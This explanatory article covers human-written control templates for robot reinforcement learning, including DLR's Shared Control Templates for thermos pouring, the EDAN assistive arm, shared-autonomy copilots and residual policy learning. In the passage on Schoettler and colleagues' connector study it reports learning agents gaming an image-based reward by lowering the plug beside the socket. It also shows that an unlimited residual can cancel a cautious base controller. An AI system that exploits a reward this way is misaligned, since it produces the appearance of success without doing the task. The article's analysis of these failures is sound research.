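# Human-authored control templates in robot reinforcement learning

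## What a control template is and why a learning robot needs one

A control template is the part of a robot's controller that a person writes in advance and that stays fixed while the robot learns. It sits between the learning program and the motors and determines which motions the program's outputs can produce. Engineers use templates when they want a robot to learn by trial and error on real hardware, where a bad trial can smash a mug or strain a joint. Shared Control Templates, a well-documented family from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), began as an aid for people with severe motor impairments and were later used to structure machine learning.

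### The vocabulary of a learning robot

Reinforcement learning is the formal name for learning by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, observes the current state of the robot and its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One attempt at the task, from reset to success, failure or time limit, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. Padalkar (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a doctoral dissertation that grew out of the DLR work, writes the quantity to maximise as

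$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at time step t, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the world.

A robot arm's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, so an arm with seven rotating joints has seven. For most household tasks, the joints matter less than the end-effector, which is the hand or whatever tool it holds. The end-effector's pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. An ordinary lower-level controller works out how the joints have to move to reach a requested pose.

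In DLR's main test task, a robot arm holds a thermos and has to empty it into a mug, with two ping-pong balls standing in for the liquid. *Guiding real-world reinforcement learning for in-contact manipulation tasks with Shared Control Templates* (Padalkar, Quere and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the state is the pose of the thermos tip relative to the tip of the mug. Without a template, the action is a velocity for the end-effector, given as six numbers. The simplest reward is 200 at the end of the episode if both balls land in the mug and −10 if the robot hits the mug or the table, with a deduction at every step that grows with the size of the action.

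At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its actions are close to random too. Even later, the agent has to keep trying actions whose results it does not know, because some of them may bring more reward than the ones it already uses. This is called exploration, and it is usually done by adding random noise to the action the policy proposes. The noise is harmless in a video game, but on a robot arm, as Padalkar points out, unstructured noise produces erratic, abrupt movement with no consistency from one moment to the next, which wears out the hardware. The agent in DLR's pouring experiments chose about ten actions a second, so independent noise would jerk the arm in unrelated directions about ten times a second while it held a thermos over a table.

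Real episodes are also slow. Standard algorithms may need thousands of them, and someone has to put the balls back after each one. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) says that large state and action spaces, low sample efficiency and strict safety constraints make it hard to learn contact-rich industrial assembly directly by trial and error. It notes that robotics has long relied on hand-made abstractions to keep such problems manageable.

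Training in simulation avoids real breakages and works for many skills. It works less well for tasks that depend on contact, such as putting a plug into a socket, because simulators have trouble reproducing the forces involved, and a policy that succeeded in simulation can fail on the arm. Padalkar grants that recent simulators have narrowed this gap for insertion tasks, but still regards the modelling effort as considerable. There is therefore demand for learning on the arm itself, which requires a way to stop the arm from doing damage while it learns.

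### Why a penalty does not solve the problem

Suppose the thermos is full and has to stay upright until it reaches the mug. The standard approach in reinforcement learning is to reduce the reward whenever the thermos tilts. But the agent can't read the reward function as a written rule. It only receives rewards for actions it has taken, so, as Padalkar, Quere and colleagues write in their 2023 conference paper *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control Templates*, "constraints can only be learned by violating them."

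In the kind of algorithm that the DLR group used, the agent maintains an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. It records the state, action, reward and next state of every step of every episode in a memory. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. A penalty enters this calculation only through the recorded reward, so if the memory holds no record of a tilted thermos, nothing in the training data marks tilting as bad. Neural networks generalise, so the robot need not spill at every angle and over every part of the table, but it does have to spill, and probably often, because early training is so noisy.

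A harsher penalty would not change this, and a robot can learn the wrong behaviour from penalties. Padalkar and colleagues ran simulated agents without a template under two learning algorithms. With the first, Soft Actor-Critic, the median training run had collisions in 12 or 20 per cent of its episodes, depending on the reward. With the second, Truncated Quantile Critics, spills and collisions fell to between 2 and 5 per cent, but in many of those runs the robot had learned not to move at all, which avoided the penalty for crashing but earned no reward for pouring. A low collision count is therefore weak evidence of safe behaviour unless the robot is also doing the task.

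The penalty also doesn't save the designer much work. The thermos should tilt only once it reaches the mug, so the reward has to change partway through. The hand-built reward in DLR's comparison penalizes rotation about any axis while the thermos tip is more than 4 centimetres from the mug. Within that distance, it rewards rotation about one axis and still penalizes rotation about the other two. To write this reward, the designer must already know when the thermos may tilt and in which direction. Padalkar and colleagues argue that the designer might as well write that knowledge as a limit on motion, which holds from the first episode, and let the agent use its trials to learn what nobody knows in advance, such as how to pour smoothly or how hard to press.

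That argument seems right for constraints that a person can state before training and that the controller can check from what it measures, such as "keep the thermos upright until it is near the mug." It doesn't cover a rule like "do not startle the person at the table," at least not in any form that a controller could use directly.

### From guided people to guided agents

Robotics already had tools for limiting motion in this way, because people need help steering robots too. An operator controlling a distant arm by video link and joystick has trouble keeping the tool on a straight line. Rosenberg (1993), in *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments*, tested whether simple computer-generated sensations of touch and sound could help with a standard remote-handling task. A virtual fixture works like a ruler, which keeps the pencil on the line while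 the person decides how fast and how far to draw.

Later work made the idea more mechanical. *Vision-Assisted Control for Manipulation Using Virtual Fixtures* (2004), which deals with manipulation at millimetre to micrometre scales, uses virtual fixtures to limit a tool's motion to a prescribed range. Some of these fixtures are hard, and others are soft enough to give way when the operator pushes. Roboticists also call virtual fixtures active constraints, the name under which they entered DLR's templates.

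The templates developed directly from EDAN (EMG-controlled Daily Assistant), a powered wheelchair with a robot arm and five-fingered hand mounted on its right side. DLR built it for people who have lost most of the use of their limbs through stroke, spinal cord injury or neuromuscular disease, many of whom cannot work a joystick. Vogel, Hagengruber and colleagues (2020) describe in *EDAN* how sensors on the skin pick up the user's remaining muscle activity (surface electromyography) and how software turns it into three continuous numbers that command a velocity.

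The user then has only three numbers to control eleven degrees of freedom, eight in the arm and three in the wheelchair, not counting the fingers. Without further help, the user has to switch between modes. One trigger signal changes which directions of hand movement the three numbers control, and a second, from a switch at the head, passes control between the arm and the wheelchair. *Functional Tasks performed by People with Severe Muscular Atrophy* (Hagengruber and Vogel, 2018) reports that a participant used three muscle-controlled degrees of freedom to drink without assistance. But pouring from a bottle requires moving and turning the hand in close coordination, and three inputs cannot control all six directions of movement and rotation at once.

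*Shared Control Templates for Assistive Robotics* (Quere, Hagengruber and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by splitting a skill into a sequence of phases, each with its own rule for what the inputs do and its own limits on motion. On the way to the mug, the three inputs change the thermos's position while the template controls its orientation. At the mug, two of those inputs tilt the thermos. The person still sets the pace and decides how much to pour. Padalkar and colleagues cite this work as showing that users finished the pouring task, on average, more than twice as fast with the template.

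The DLR group then replaced the person with a learning agent, connected to the same three inputs. For the pouring task, they reused the template from the wheelchair. They describe the good fit as a serendipitous discovery and give three reasons for it. First, a template built for a limited input device needs few inputs, three instead of six for pouring, so the agent has fewer combinations to search. Second, users differ in how they like to do things and want to feel in charge, so the template has to leave them some freedom, which an agent can use to explore. Third, shared control often limits the range of motion for safety, and the same limits apply when an agent sends random commands.

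The last reason matters most for training on a real arm, but it deserves some suspicion. A person steering EDAN watches the drink and wants it to end up in the mug, while an untrained agent has no such aim. Limits that were good enough for a cooperative user may therefore have gaps that only random actions would expose, such as a movement that drives the thermos into the underside of a shelf. The pouring template led to no collisions during training on hardware, but the group tried it there in only one setting, with a fixed mug in a known position. Whether a template written for people is also safe for an agent to use has to be checked case by case.

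### The reverse arrangement

Researchers also use "shared autonomy" for systems in which a human operates the machine and a learned agent assists. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because both combine human and machine contributions to one motion, but their safety comes from different sources.

*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) describes a learned copilot that helps people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, and land a real quadrotor drone. The lander's copilot observes position, orientation and speed, but not where the flags are. At each step, the copilot estimates the value of every available action, keeps those close enough in value to the best, and executes the one nearest to the pilot's command. A constant α sets the tolerance, from 0, where the copilot always executes its best-rated action regardless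 of the command, to 1, where it always executes the pilot's command. People who rarely won the game alone did much better with the copilot.

Lunar Lander has only a handful of discrete actions, so the "nearest" one is easy to find. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) extended the approach to continuous controls by having an agent, the copilot, add a correction to the human's command. Training makes the correction as small as possible, on average, while keeping the expected score for things like not crashing above a threshold. Sixteen volunteers landed successfully about 90 per cent of the time with the copilot. In simulation, a copilot trained with pilots that imitated human novices cut those pilots' crash rate from 99.6 to 1.5 per cent, but their rate of successful landings between the flags stayed at 0.3 per cent.

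Both systems learn their protective behaviour through training. Schaff and Walter trained their copilot for 100 million time steps in simulation, and Reddy also pretrained in simulation to spare human users the early stages. The threshold in Schaff and Walter's method constrains an average, so it does not rule out a crash on any particular flight. With a control template, a person sets the limits before the first episode and the agent learns within them. The template can therefore protect the robot during training, before a learned assistant can offer much help.

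### What the limits cost

A template keeps the robot from damaging itself with the motions it excludes, but it also keeps the agent from learning from them. DLR's pouring template, for example, allows no horizontal movement while the thermos is pouring. This prevents a random action from sweeping the stream across the table, but it also means the agent can never discover that a sideways nudge in mid-pour would correct for a thermos that arrived slightly off-centre. The agent has to line up the thermos better beforehand instead. This tradeoff is good when the person who wrote the template knew which motions were useless or dangerous, as people generally do with bottles, doors and other objects made for a purpose. It gets worse the less that person knew. Padalkar and colleagues call their approach less suited to juggling, catching a ball in a cup, or walking, where the motion that works is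 much harder to write down in advance.

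## Writing the template's phases, inputs and limits

The first step in writing a template is to separate what the robot must do because of the objects it handles from what nobody knows until the robot tries. Padalkar and colleagues follow the rule "What is known should not be learned."

A template for pouring specifies that the thermos travels upright, that its opening ends up over the mug, and that it then tips towards the mug rather than to one side. It leaves open the route, the speed, the height and the timing of the tilt. Templates for tasks that depend on contact fix different things. For example, DLR's template for inserting a clamp into a table fixes the clamp's orientation and leaves the pushing to the agent.

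### From three numbers to a pose

Quere and colleagues defined the format in 2020, and Quere (2024), in *Learning and designing shared control skills from demonstrations for assistive robots*, a doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of it. In every phase, three functions run one after another at each time step:

$$\text{map}_q:\ \mathbb{R}^n \to SE(3), \qquad a_t \mapsto \Delta H, \qquad n \le 6$$

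$$\text{displace}_q:\ SE(3) \times SE(3) \to SE(3), \qquad (H_t, \Delta H) \mapsto H^{\text{im}}_{t+1}$$

$$\text{project}_q:\ SE(3) \to SE(3), \qquad H^{\text{im}}_{t+1} \mapsto H^{\text{ac}}_{t+1}$$

SE(3) is the set of all poses H of a rigid object, with the orientation written as a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. A displacement ΔH belongs to the same set, since it also consists of a shift and a turn. The subscript q stands for the current phase, so each phase has its own versions of the three functions.

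*Map* turns the n inputs into a small displacement. Padalkar and colleagues say that most tasks rarely need more than three inputs. The simplest mapping multiplies each input, a value between −1 and 1, by a maximum speed and the length of the time step. A designer can also weight the inputs. For instance, when a user pulls a drawer open, Quere's template scales down sideways commands so a shaky signal still produces a fairly straight pull.

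*Displace* applies the displacement to the current pose, which Quere defines as the pose the template last requested, not the one the sensors measure. Together, *map* and *displace* make up the input mapping. The designer also chooses the point on which the mapping acts. The pouring template rotates the thermos about its tip, because rotating it about the robot's hand would swing the opening away from the mug. The software works out where the tip is relative to the hand, moves the tip, and then calculates where the hand has to go.

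*Project* is the active constraint. If the displaced pose lies outside the permitted set, this function moves it back inside before the robot acts on it, and neither a user nor an agent can override it by pushing harder. A constraint can fix one of the six pose numbers, make one number depend on another, or keep the hand on a line or inside a shape such as a cone. The designer can choose the direction of projection, because the nearest permitted point is not always the best one. For example, if a hand reaching for a door handle presses against the wall of a cone, it should slide towards the cone's tip, where the handle is.

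A phase can have several constraints, and the software applies them in order. Quere notes that the method doesn't detect conflicts between them. A second projection could therefore push a pose out of the set that the first one enforced, and the designer has to prevent this.

Designers can often express the same limit as an input mapping or as an active constraint. To keep a hand on the circular path of a door handle, they can map the input to motion along the circle, or they can allow free movement in a plane and project the result onto the circle. An input mapping only restricts changes, so if the hand isn't on the circle at the start, it stays off it, while an active constraint brings it back. A constraint therefore looks like the better choice for safety limits.

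### Moving between phases

The phases form a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with rules for changing from one to another. Quere's definition includes a starting state and an exit. The rules mostly depend on transition distances:

$$d_t = f_q(s_t)$$

Here s is the robot's current state and f is a measurement the designer picks for the phase, such as the distance between two objects. When f crosses a threshold, the next phase begins. Padalkar and colleagues choose measurements that shrink steadily as the robot approaches the next phase, which also lets them derive a reward from the template.

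Quere's templates can also change phase when the user presses a trigger or when the robot senses a force, such as 8 newtons from the table as it sets an object down. He generally avoids rules based on elapsed time so that users can go at their own pace. This also helps an untrained agent, which may wander for most of an episode, because a timer could start the pouring phase while the thermos was still over bare table.

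If the conditions for going from phase A to phase B and from B to A are both true, the machine flips between the phases at every step. Lag causes a less obvious problem, because the template only outputs a target and the arm takes time to reach it. On EDAN, the template computes a new target 30 times a second, and a separate program, the interpolator, turns these targets into a smooth path with 1,000 points a second, within set speed limits. If one phase requires a particular orientation and the target crosses into the next phase before the hand has finished turning, the hand enters the new phase at the wrong angle. The size of the error depends on how fast the user was going.

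Quere delays the phase change until the interpolated pose has almost caught up. Until then, the template discards commands that lead further into the new phase but still executes those that lead back. This seems at least as useful for an agent, whose early commands are far more erratic than a person's.

### The three phases of pouring

In the Translational phase, the three inputs move the thermos forwards and backwards, left and right, and up and down, but do not rotate it. An active constraint keeps the thermos above the table. The phase ends when the tip of the thermos is less than 0.3 metres from the tip of the mug.

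The published versions measure this slightly differently. Padalkar and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two tips, while the file in Quere's thesis uses only the horizontal distance, on the assumption that the mug is upright. With the thermos 40 centimetres directly above the mug, the task would already be in the next phase under Quere's rule but not under Padalkar's. A designer who copies the threshold therefore also has to copy the way the distance is measured.

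The thermos might already lean when the phase begins, so leaving rotation out of the inputs does not guarantee that it is upright, and a constraint is needed. Quere gives the example of limiting a bottle's tilt to 0.24 radians (about 14 degrees) so that it doesn't spill. A limit this low makes sense only before pouring starts, since the Pour phase begins at 1 radian.

In the Tilt phase, the inputs still move the thermos in three directions, but a constraint now tips it further as it gets closer to the mug and straightens it as it moves away. The template also turns the hand so that the wrist joint does most of the tipping, which gives the arm more room to move. If the thermos moves more than 0.3 metres from the mug, the Translational phase resumes.

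The Pour phase begins when the tilt exceeds 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. Padalkar and colleagues list the distance between the tips as the transition distance for the Tilt phase, although their diagram gives the threshold as a tilt. The two are compatible because, under the constraint, reaching a certain tilt means reaching a certain distance.

In the Pour phase, the third input raises and lowers the thermos, and the first two control its tilt. The template takes the direction in which these two inputs point, works out how much of it lies towards the mug, and turns the thermos about its tip by a corresponding amount:

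$$\text{change in tilt} \propto a_1 e_1 + a_2 e_2$$

where (e₁, e₂) is the horizontal direction from the thermos to the mug. A push towards the mug, which used to move the thermos closer, now tips it further, and a push at right angles does nothing. Quere designed it this way so that users could keep pushing in the same direction throughout and need not notice the change of phase. For an agent, it means that one simple habit, pushing towards the mug, makes progress in all three phases.

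Constraints keep the thermos above the table and the mug, and limit its tilt to prevent excessive pouring. If the tilt falls below 1 radian, the template returns to the Tilt phase. The transition distance is the tilting angle, which Padalkar and colleagues write as α. Their general rule requires this distance to shrink as pouring proceeds, so α has to be read as the angle remaining.

This version of the Pour phase relies on knowing where the mug is, because no input can move the stream sideways. Quere considers an alternative in which the first two inputs keep moving the thermos horizontally and the third tilts it. That version would better tolerate errors in the mug's estimated position, but would require more precise commands and be less intuitive.

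### One time step in the Tilt phase

The following numbers are illustrative, except for the time step of 1/30 second, which is EDAN's. The rim of the mug is 100 millimetres above the table, and the tip of the thermos is 200 millimetres short of it horizontally, at a height of 251. The tips are thus about 25 centimetres apart, which puts the template in its Tilt phase. The maximum speed is 0.15 metres a second, and the tip has to stay at least 250 millimetres above the table so that the base of the thermos clears it. For a horizontal distance d in metres, the constraint on tilt is

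$$\alpha = \frac{0.30 - d}{0.25}\ \text{radians}$$

so the thermos is upright at 30 centimetres and reaches 1 radian at 5. At the start of the step, d is 0.2 and the tilt is 0.4 radians.

The agent now outputs 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, meaning mostly towards the mug, a little to the left and somewhat downwards. *Map* multiplies each number by 0.15 × 1/30 metres, or 5 millimetres, to get a displacement of 4 millimetres forwards, 1.5 to the left and 2 down, without any rotation. *Displace* adds this to the current pose. The tip is then 1 millimetre too low, so *Project* raises it and recalculates the tilt for the new distance of 196 millimetres.

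| | Along the line to the mug (mm) | To the left (mm) | Height (mm) | Tilt (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −200.0 | 0.0 | 251.0 | 0.400 |
| After *displace* | −196.0 | 1.5 | 249.0 | 0.400 |
| After *project* | −196.0 | 1.5 | 250.0 | 0.416 |

The template also turns the direction of tilt by just under half a degree, so that the thermos still points at the mug, and fixes the thermos's remaining rotation. It has now turned the agent's three numbers into a complete pose for the robot. If the agent next pushed straight down at full strength, the tip would not move, because *project* would return it to 250 millimetres every time.

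Quere's full procedure also limits speed, once after *displace* and again after *project*. The tilt in the example changes at 0.48 radians a second. With a limit of 0.3, the final target would be 0.410 radians instead of 0.416, slightly less than the constraint requires. This is harmless on the way in, but on the way out the same limit could leave the thermos tipped further than the constraint allows for a moment. Because the speed limit is applied last, the template can briefly output a pose outside its own permitted set, so designers should leave a margin.

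### What human users did with the template

In Quere's pilot study, three able-bodied participants each had three practice runs with advice and then one run without advice. Using a joystick that moves in three dimensions, they took an average of 37 seconds to pour with the template and 95 seconds under direct control. The template's designer averaged 30 seconds with the template and 67 seconds under direct control over ten trials. Much of the difference came from switching between moving and rotating the hand. Under direct control, even an expert had to switch an average of 6.7 times per trial.

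Participants did worse with muscle sensors. Only one of the three, an expert in both the system and the sensors, could pour with them. Another opened the drawer and went through the door but could not pour, and the third, who was new to both the system and the sensors, completed none of the tasks. A template limits what poor commands can do, but it can't turn them into a successful pour, whether they come from a person or an untrained agent.

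Quere also reports on three people with motor impairments, two of whom used EDAN in their own homes. By their fourth session, these two took 4 minutes 15 seconds and 3 minutes 39 seconds to pick up a bottle, pour, put the bottle down, drink from the mug and return it. Quere acknowledges that no large group has tested the method. But these two used the template for real drinks in ordinary rooms, under conditions more varied than any the learning agent later faced.

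The template takes only three numbers as input and works the same way whatever their source, so Padalkar and colleagues did not have to change it for their agent. Bustamante, Quere and colleagues had already supplied the inputs from a program in *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance*, where users could hand a task over partway through to software that generated the commands.

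Besides supplying three numbers, a human user could correct the template's aim. If the camera misjudges the mug's position by 5 centimetres, the template will aim the stream 5 centimetres to the side. A person can see that the aim will be off, switch to a correction mode and move the arm to the right place. The software then shifts its stored position of the mug by the same amount. DLR's agent had no correction mode, and could do without one only because the mug stayed in the same place. Reusing the template elsewhere would require another way to check the mug's position.

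### How much work a template takes

The obvious objection to all this is the labour. Rewards have a reputation for being the easier thing to write, and Padalkar and colleagues dispute it. They argue that limits on motion are often no harder to design than a good shaped reward, which is a reward given at each step for progress. As evidence, they compare what a designer has to specify in each phase of pouring, here in condensed form:

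| Phase | Shaped reward | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Translational | Reward approach; penalize rotation and collisions | Inputs change position only; stay above the table |
| Tilt | Reward approach and tilting together; penalize other motion and collisions | Inputs change position; distance sets tilt; stay above the table |
| Pour | Reward tilting towards the mug; penalize sideways motion and collisions | Inputs change height and tilt; stay above the table and mug |

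The two columns clearly draw on the same knowledge. The reward also needs weights, as the formula for the hand-built one in their experiments shows:

$$r_t = r^{\text{dist}}_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\, r^{\text{tilt}}_t - a_t^{\top} a_t + r_T$$

The first term adds 15 for every metre the thermos moves closer to the mug, plus 0.2 for each step spent within 4 centimetres of it. The tilt term subtracts 1 per radian of unwanted rotation and, near the mug, adds 20 per radian of rotation in the right direction. The third term penalizes large actions, and the last is the reward or penalty at the end of the episode.

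A designer can measure the template's 0.3 metres with a ruler, but weights like 15, 20 and ¼ have meaning only relative to each other. With these weights, an agent earns 0.15 for moving 1 centimetre closer to the mug, and would have to rotate the thermos by 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, to lose as much through the tilt term. The agent can therefore tilt the thermos a good deal on the way and still gain reward overall, although it would lose the 200 points for success if it spilled. A designer who noticed this would change the weights and train again, and every new attempt on a real arm would bring more spills.

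But the same arithmetic also weakens the comparison, because a more careful designer might have written a better reward. The reward in the experiments is simpler than the one in the table, with two phases instead of three. Padalkar and colleagues don't report how many hours or revisions either the reward or the template took. The pouring experiment couldn't have measured the effort of writing a new template, since it used an existing one.

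They concede in the 2024 paper that designing SCTs "can be cumbersome, especially for new tasks." Quere, who helped develop the format and co-wrote both papers, calls the work labour-intensive. In *A probabilistic approach for learning and adapting shared control skills* (2024), Quere and three colleagues add that it takes expertise in robotics.

The DLR team's preparations for the Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology, show what writing a template can involve. For the task of taking a parcel out of a mailbox, a heavily guided template needed a dozen stages, including pressing on the front of the box, sliding the fingers up until they caught the hatch, pulling it open, and easing the parcel out far enough to grip. The team came to prefer a much simpler version that left more to the user. Over three months of weekly sessions, they loosened other templates in the same way, at the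 request of the man who would operate the robot. They won, but the templates took a lot of tuning, some of it to suit his preferences rather than the task.

Later templates should take less work to write than the first. Quere and colleagues write them in a readable text format, so a designer can edit one without changing the control software. The files refer to "the target" or "the grasped object", and the robot fills in the details from a database when it starts the task. Designers can also import phases, or a whole template, into a new one. For example, the phases that guide a hand to a handle work for both doors and fridges.

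The claim of equal effort is therefore plausible for pouring, and if so, the template is the better choice because it also protects the robot during training. For an unfamiliar task on a robot without such a library, a template will probably take longer to write than a first attempt at a reward. Quere considered the work of writing templates enough of an obstacle to devote two chapters of the thesis to learning parts of them from demonstrations.

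## Choosing how the agent acts on the controller

DLR's agent acts on its template the way a wheelchair user does, by supplying three numbers. Engineers have also connected learning agents to fixed controllers in other ways, some of which let the agent undo what the controller does.

| Connection | What the agent sets | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Template inputs | A few input numbers | The motions those numbers can produce |
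| Residual | A correction to a command | The program that issues the command |
| Parameters | Settings such as stride length or stiffness | The form of the motion or response |
| Switching | Which controller runs next | What each controller does |

Template inputs suit tasks like pouring, where a person can describe the permitted motions in advance but doesn't know which of them works best. The agent can't change the template's constraints or use a motion that the inputs leave out. But someone has to write the template first. Factories often have a controller that already does most of the job, and it may be quicker to keep that controller and let an agent correct it.

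### Adding a correction to a base controller

Two groups proposed this independently in 2018. A base controller runs as usual, and the agent adds a correction, called the residual, to its command:

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + u_{\text{agent}}$$

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, write the reward as the sum of a part that depends only on the robot, such as how close the gripper is to its goal, and a part that depends on the objects, such as whether they stay upright. Engineers know how an arm moves, so a conventional controller can move the gripper to its goal. The objects' motion depends on friction and contact, which are hard to model, so the agent learns to deal with those.

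Their algorithm repeats four steps throughout every episode:

1. The policy proposes an action for the current state, and the program adds exploration noise to it. The result is u_agent.
2. The base controller calculates u_base from the same state, and the robot executes the sum.
3. The program stores the state, u_agent and the next state in memory.
4. It draws a sample of stored steps and updates the policy with them.

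The memory holds the agent's own action rather than the sum. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, explain why this works. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, then an agent with a base controller underneath it faces a slightly different world:

$$T_{\text{base}}(s, a, s') = T(s,\ u_{\text{base}}(s) + a,\ s')$$

The base controller is now part of the agent's environment, so any standard algorithm for continuous actions can train the agent. The memory stores only the agent's own action, because storing the sum of that action and the controller's command would pair each result with the wrong action. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a proposal for improving robot policies after imitation learning, also stores the action the agent chose, even when a constraint layer clips the command before it reaches the robot.

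Johannink and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint Sawyer arm, which had to insert a block between two standing blocks without moving them or tipping them over. With the standing blocks straight, the base controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, both alone and combined with the learned agent. They then randomly set each standing block straight or turned it 20 degrees in either direction. The base controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the combination in 15. Training took about 8,000 time steps, or roughly three hours, during which the agent learned to nudge the blocks into line without knocking them down.

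This experiment was small and covered only one task, and a failure did no more than topple a block. But it shows a real arm learning, in an afternoon, something useful that its programmers would have had trouble writing down. An agent without the base controller learned more slowly and visited a wider range of states during training, which Johannink and colleagues note could be dangerous on hardware.

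Silver and colleagues worked only in simulation but tried six tasks, most of them with a base controller that had a known defect. They give success rates, here rounded, for five:

| Task | Defect of the base controller | Base alone | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | Plans with coarse, discrete moves | 50% | 100% |
| Push a slippery cube | Expects over five times the friction | 45% | 100% |
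| Pick up and place a cube | Overreacts, so the hand oscillates | 50% | 100% |
| Drag a cube with a hook | Receives noisy positions | 15% | 80% |
| Drag varied objects over bumps with a hook | Receives no data on shapes or bumps | 55% | Just under 80% |

In the sixth task, the controller for an arm pushing a cylinder was a planner that used a learned model of the world. The residual improved on that planner and matched an agent trained from scratch while using less data. Agents trained from scratch also mastered the first three tasks in the table, although they needed nearly ten times as many steps as the residual to learn picking and placing, and they failed at both hook tasks.

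A base controller helps both by guiding the agent's exploration during training and by remaining part of the final system. Silver and colleagues separated these effects by training another agent that sometimes executed the base controller's actions while learning but had to do the task alone afterwards. Its results fell about midway between learning from scratch and learning a residual.

The most practical test came from some of the researchers behind the block experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) had a real Sawyer arm push three kinds of electrical connector into their sockets. The base controller moved the plug towards the socket's stored position at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The agent saw a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image, and its reward depended on how closely that image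 matched a picture of the finished job. Each percentage below comes from 25 attempts after training with Soft Actor-Critic. The number after the slash is for a stored position that was wrong by up to a millimetre.

| Connector | Base alone | Agent alone | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 100 / 60% | 36 / 32% | 100 / 80% |
| D-Sub | 100 / 44% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 64% |
| Model-E (waterproof) | 52 / 24% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 76% |

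The paper's text reports 16 successes out of 25 for the Model-E with a wrong position, which is 64 per cent, not 76. Both figures are far above the base controller's 24 per cent.

Agents that worked alone sometimes exploited the reward by lowering the plug in front of or behind the socket, which made the picture look about right. With the residual, the base controller kept pulling the plug sideways towards the socket, which prevented this without any explicit rule against it.

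A residual is a good choice when a controller already brings the tool close to the goal and the remaining difficulty is small, local and hard to model, as with connectors and tight-fitting blocks. It's a worse choice when no available controller gets near the goal, or when the base controller is the only thing that keeps the robot safe.

### An unlimited residual can cancel the base controller

Nothing in the sum protects the base controller's share of it. For any command v that the robot can execute, the agent can output

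$$u_{\text{agent}} = v - u_{\text{base}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = v$$

With an unlimited residual, the robot can execute the same commands as it could without a base controller. The base controller still changes the agent's starting behavior and what it tries early on.

Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to the commands in simulation, as a badly calibrated machine might. The base controller performed worse on its own, but the residual learned to compensate for the error. This is useful when the base controller is wrong. However, the agent learns what is wrong only from the reward, so it can also learn to cancel a cautious slowdown near the table.

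A more worrying case comes from the connector study, where Schoettler and colleagues also trained the image-based residual with TD3 instead of Soft Actor-Critic. Compared with the base controller alone, adding the TD3 residual cut success from 100 per cent to zero on the USB connector, from 100 to 52 per cent on the D-Sub, and from 52 per cent to zero on the Model-E. Schoettler and colleagues describe the two algorithms as comparable when combined with a base controller, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They also report that TD3's actions drifted towards the extremes of the permitted range, while Soft Actor-Critic's stayed more moderate. A residual stuck at its maximum would explain the failures, though they mention it only as a likely reason for poor robustness.

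A limit on the residual protects the base controller only if it is small compared with the commands that matter for safety. In the tasks of Silver and colleagues, every action lies between −1 and 1, and the residual has the same range as the base controller. If the base controller outputs 0.6, adding a residual of −0.6 stops the robot, and adding −1 reverses it.

Some recent designs limit the residual so that the agent cannot override the base controller entirely. *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control Through FABRIK* (2026) describes a cable-driven arm whose residual can change each cable by at most 20 millimetres per step, about 28 per cent of the cable's range. After training, the combination was still less accurate than the base controller alone. However, the combination was tested from harder starting states and with sensor noise amplified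 five times, and the designers present it as a proof of concept with training unfinished. Still, limiting the residual only restricts how much harm the agent can do and doesn't ensure that the agent helps.

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed limit with one that depends on the agent's uncertainty. The method combines the actions proposed by the agent and the hand-written controller, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The hand-written controller dominates in unfamiliar states, and the agent takes over as it gains experience. This limit is more flexible than a fixed one but also weaker, since a neural network can have low uncertainty about a wrong action. The method also relies on the hand-written controller being cautious, which Rana and colleagues state as an assumption.

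### How far a limited residual can push the robot

With a fixed limit, a designer can calculate the worst case. Let e be the distance between the tool and the base controller's target along one axis. The base controller moves the tool towards the target at a speed of k times the distance, and the agent adds a velocity r:

$$\dot{e} = -k e + r, \qquad |r| \le r_{\max}$$

Suppose e is larger than r_max/k. Then the base controller's speed towards the target, ke, is greater than r_max, and the distance shrinks whatever the agent does. The same holds on the other side of the target. An error that starts within r_max/k therefore stays there, and one that starts outside shrinks towards that range. Solving the equation shows how quickly:

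$$|e(t)| \le |e(0)|\,\exp(-kt) + \frac{r_{\max}}{k}\bigl(1 - \exp(-kt)\bigr)$$

The first term decays to zero, leaving r_max/k. With k = 1 per second and r_max = 1 centimetre per second, the tool settles within 1 centimetre of the target. If it starts 5 centimetres away, it is within 1.2 centimetres after three seconds, even if the agent pushes outwards at full strength throughout. The result does not depend on training, so it holds for untrained, trained and broken agents.

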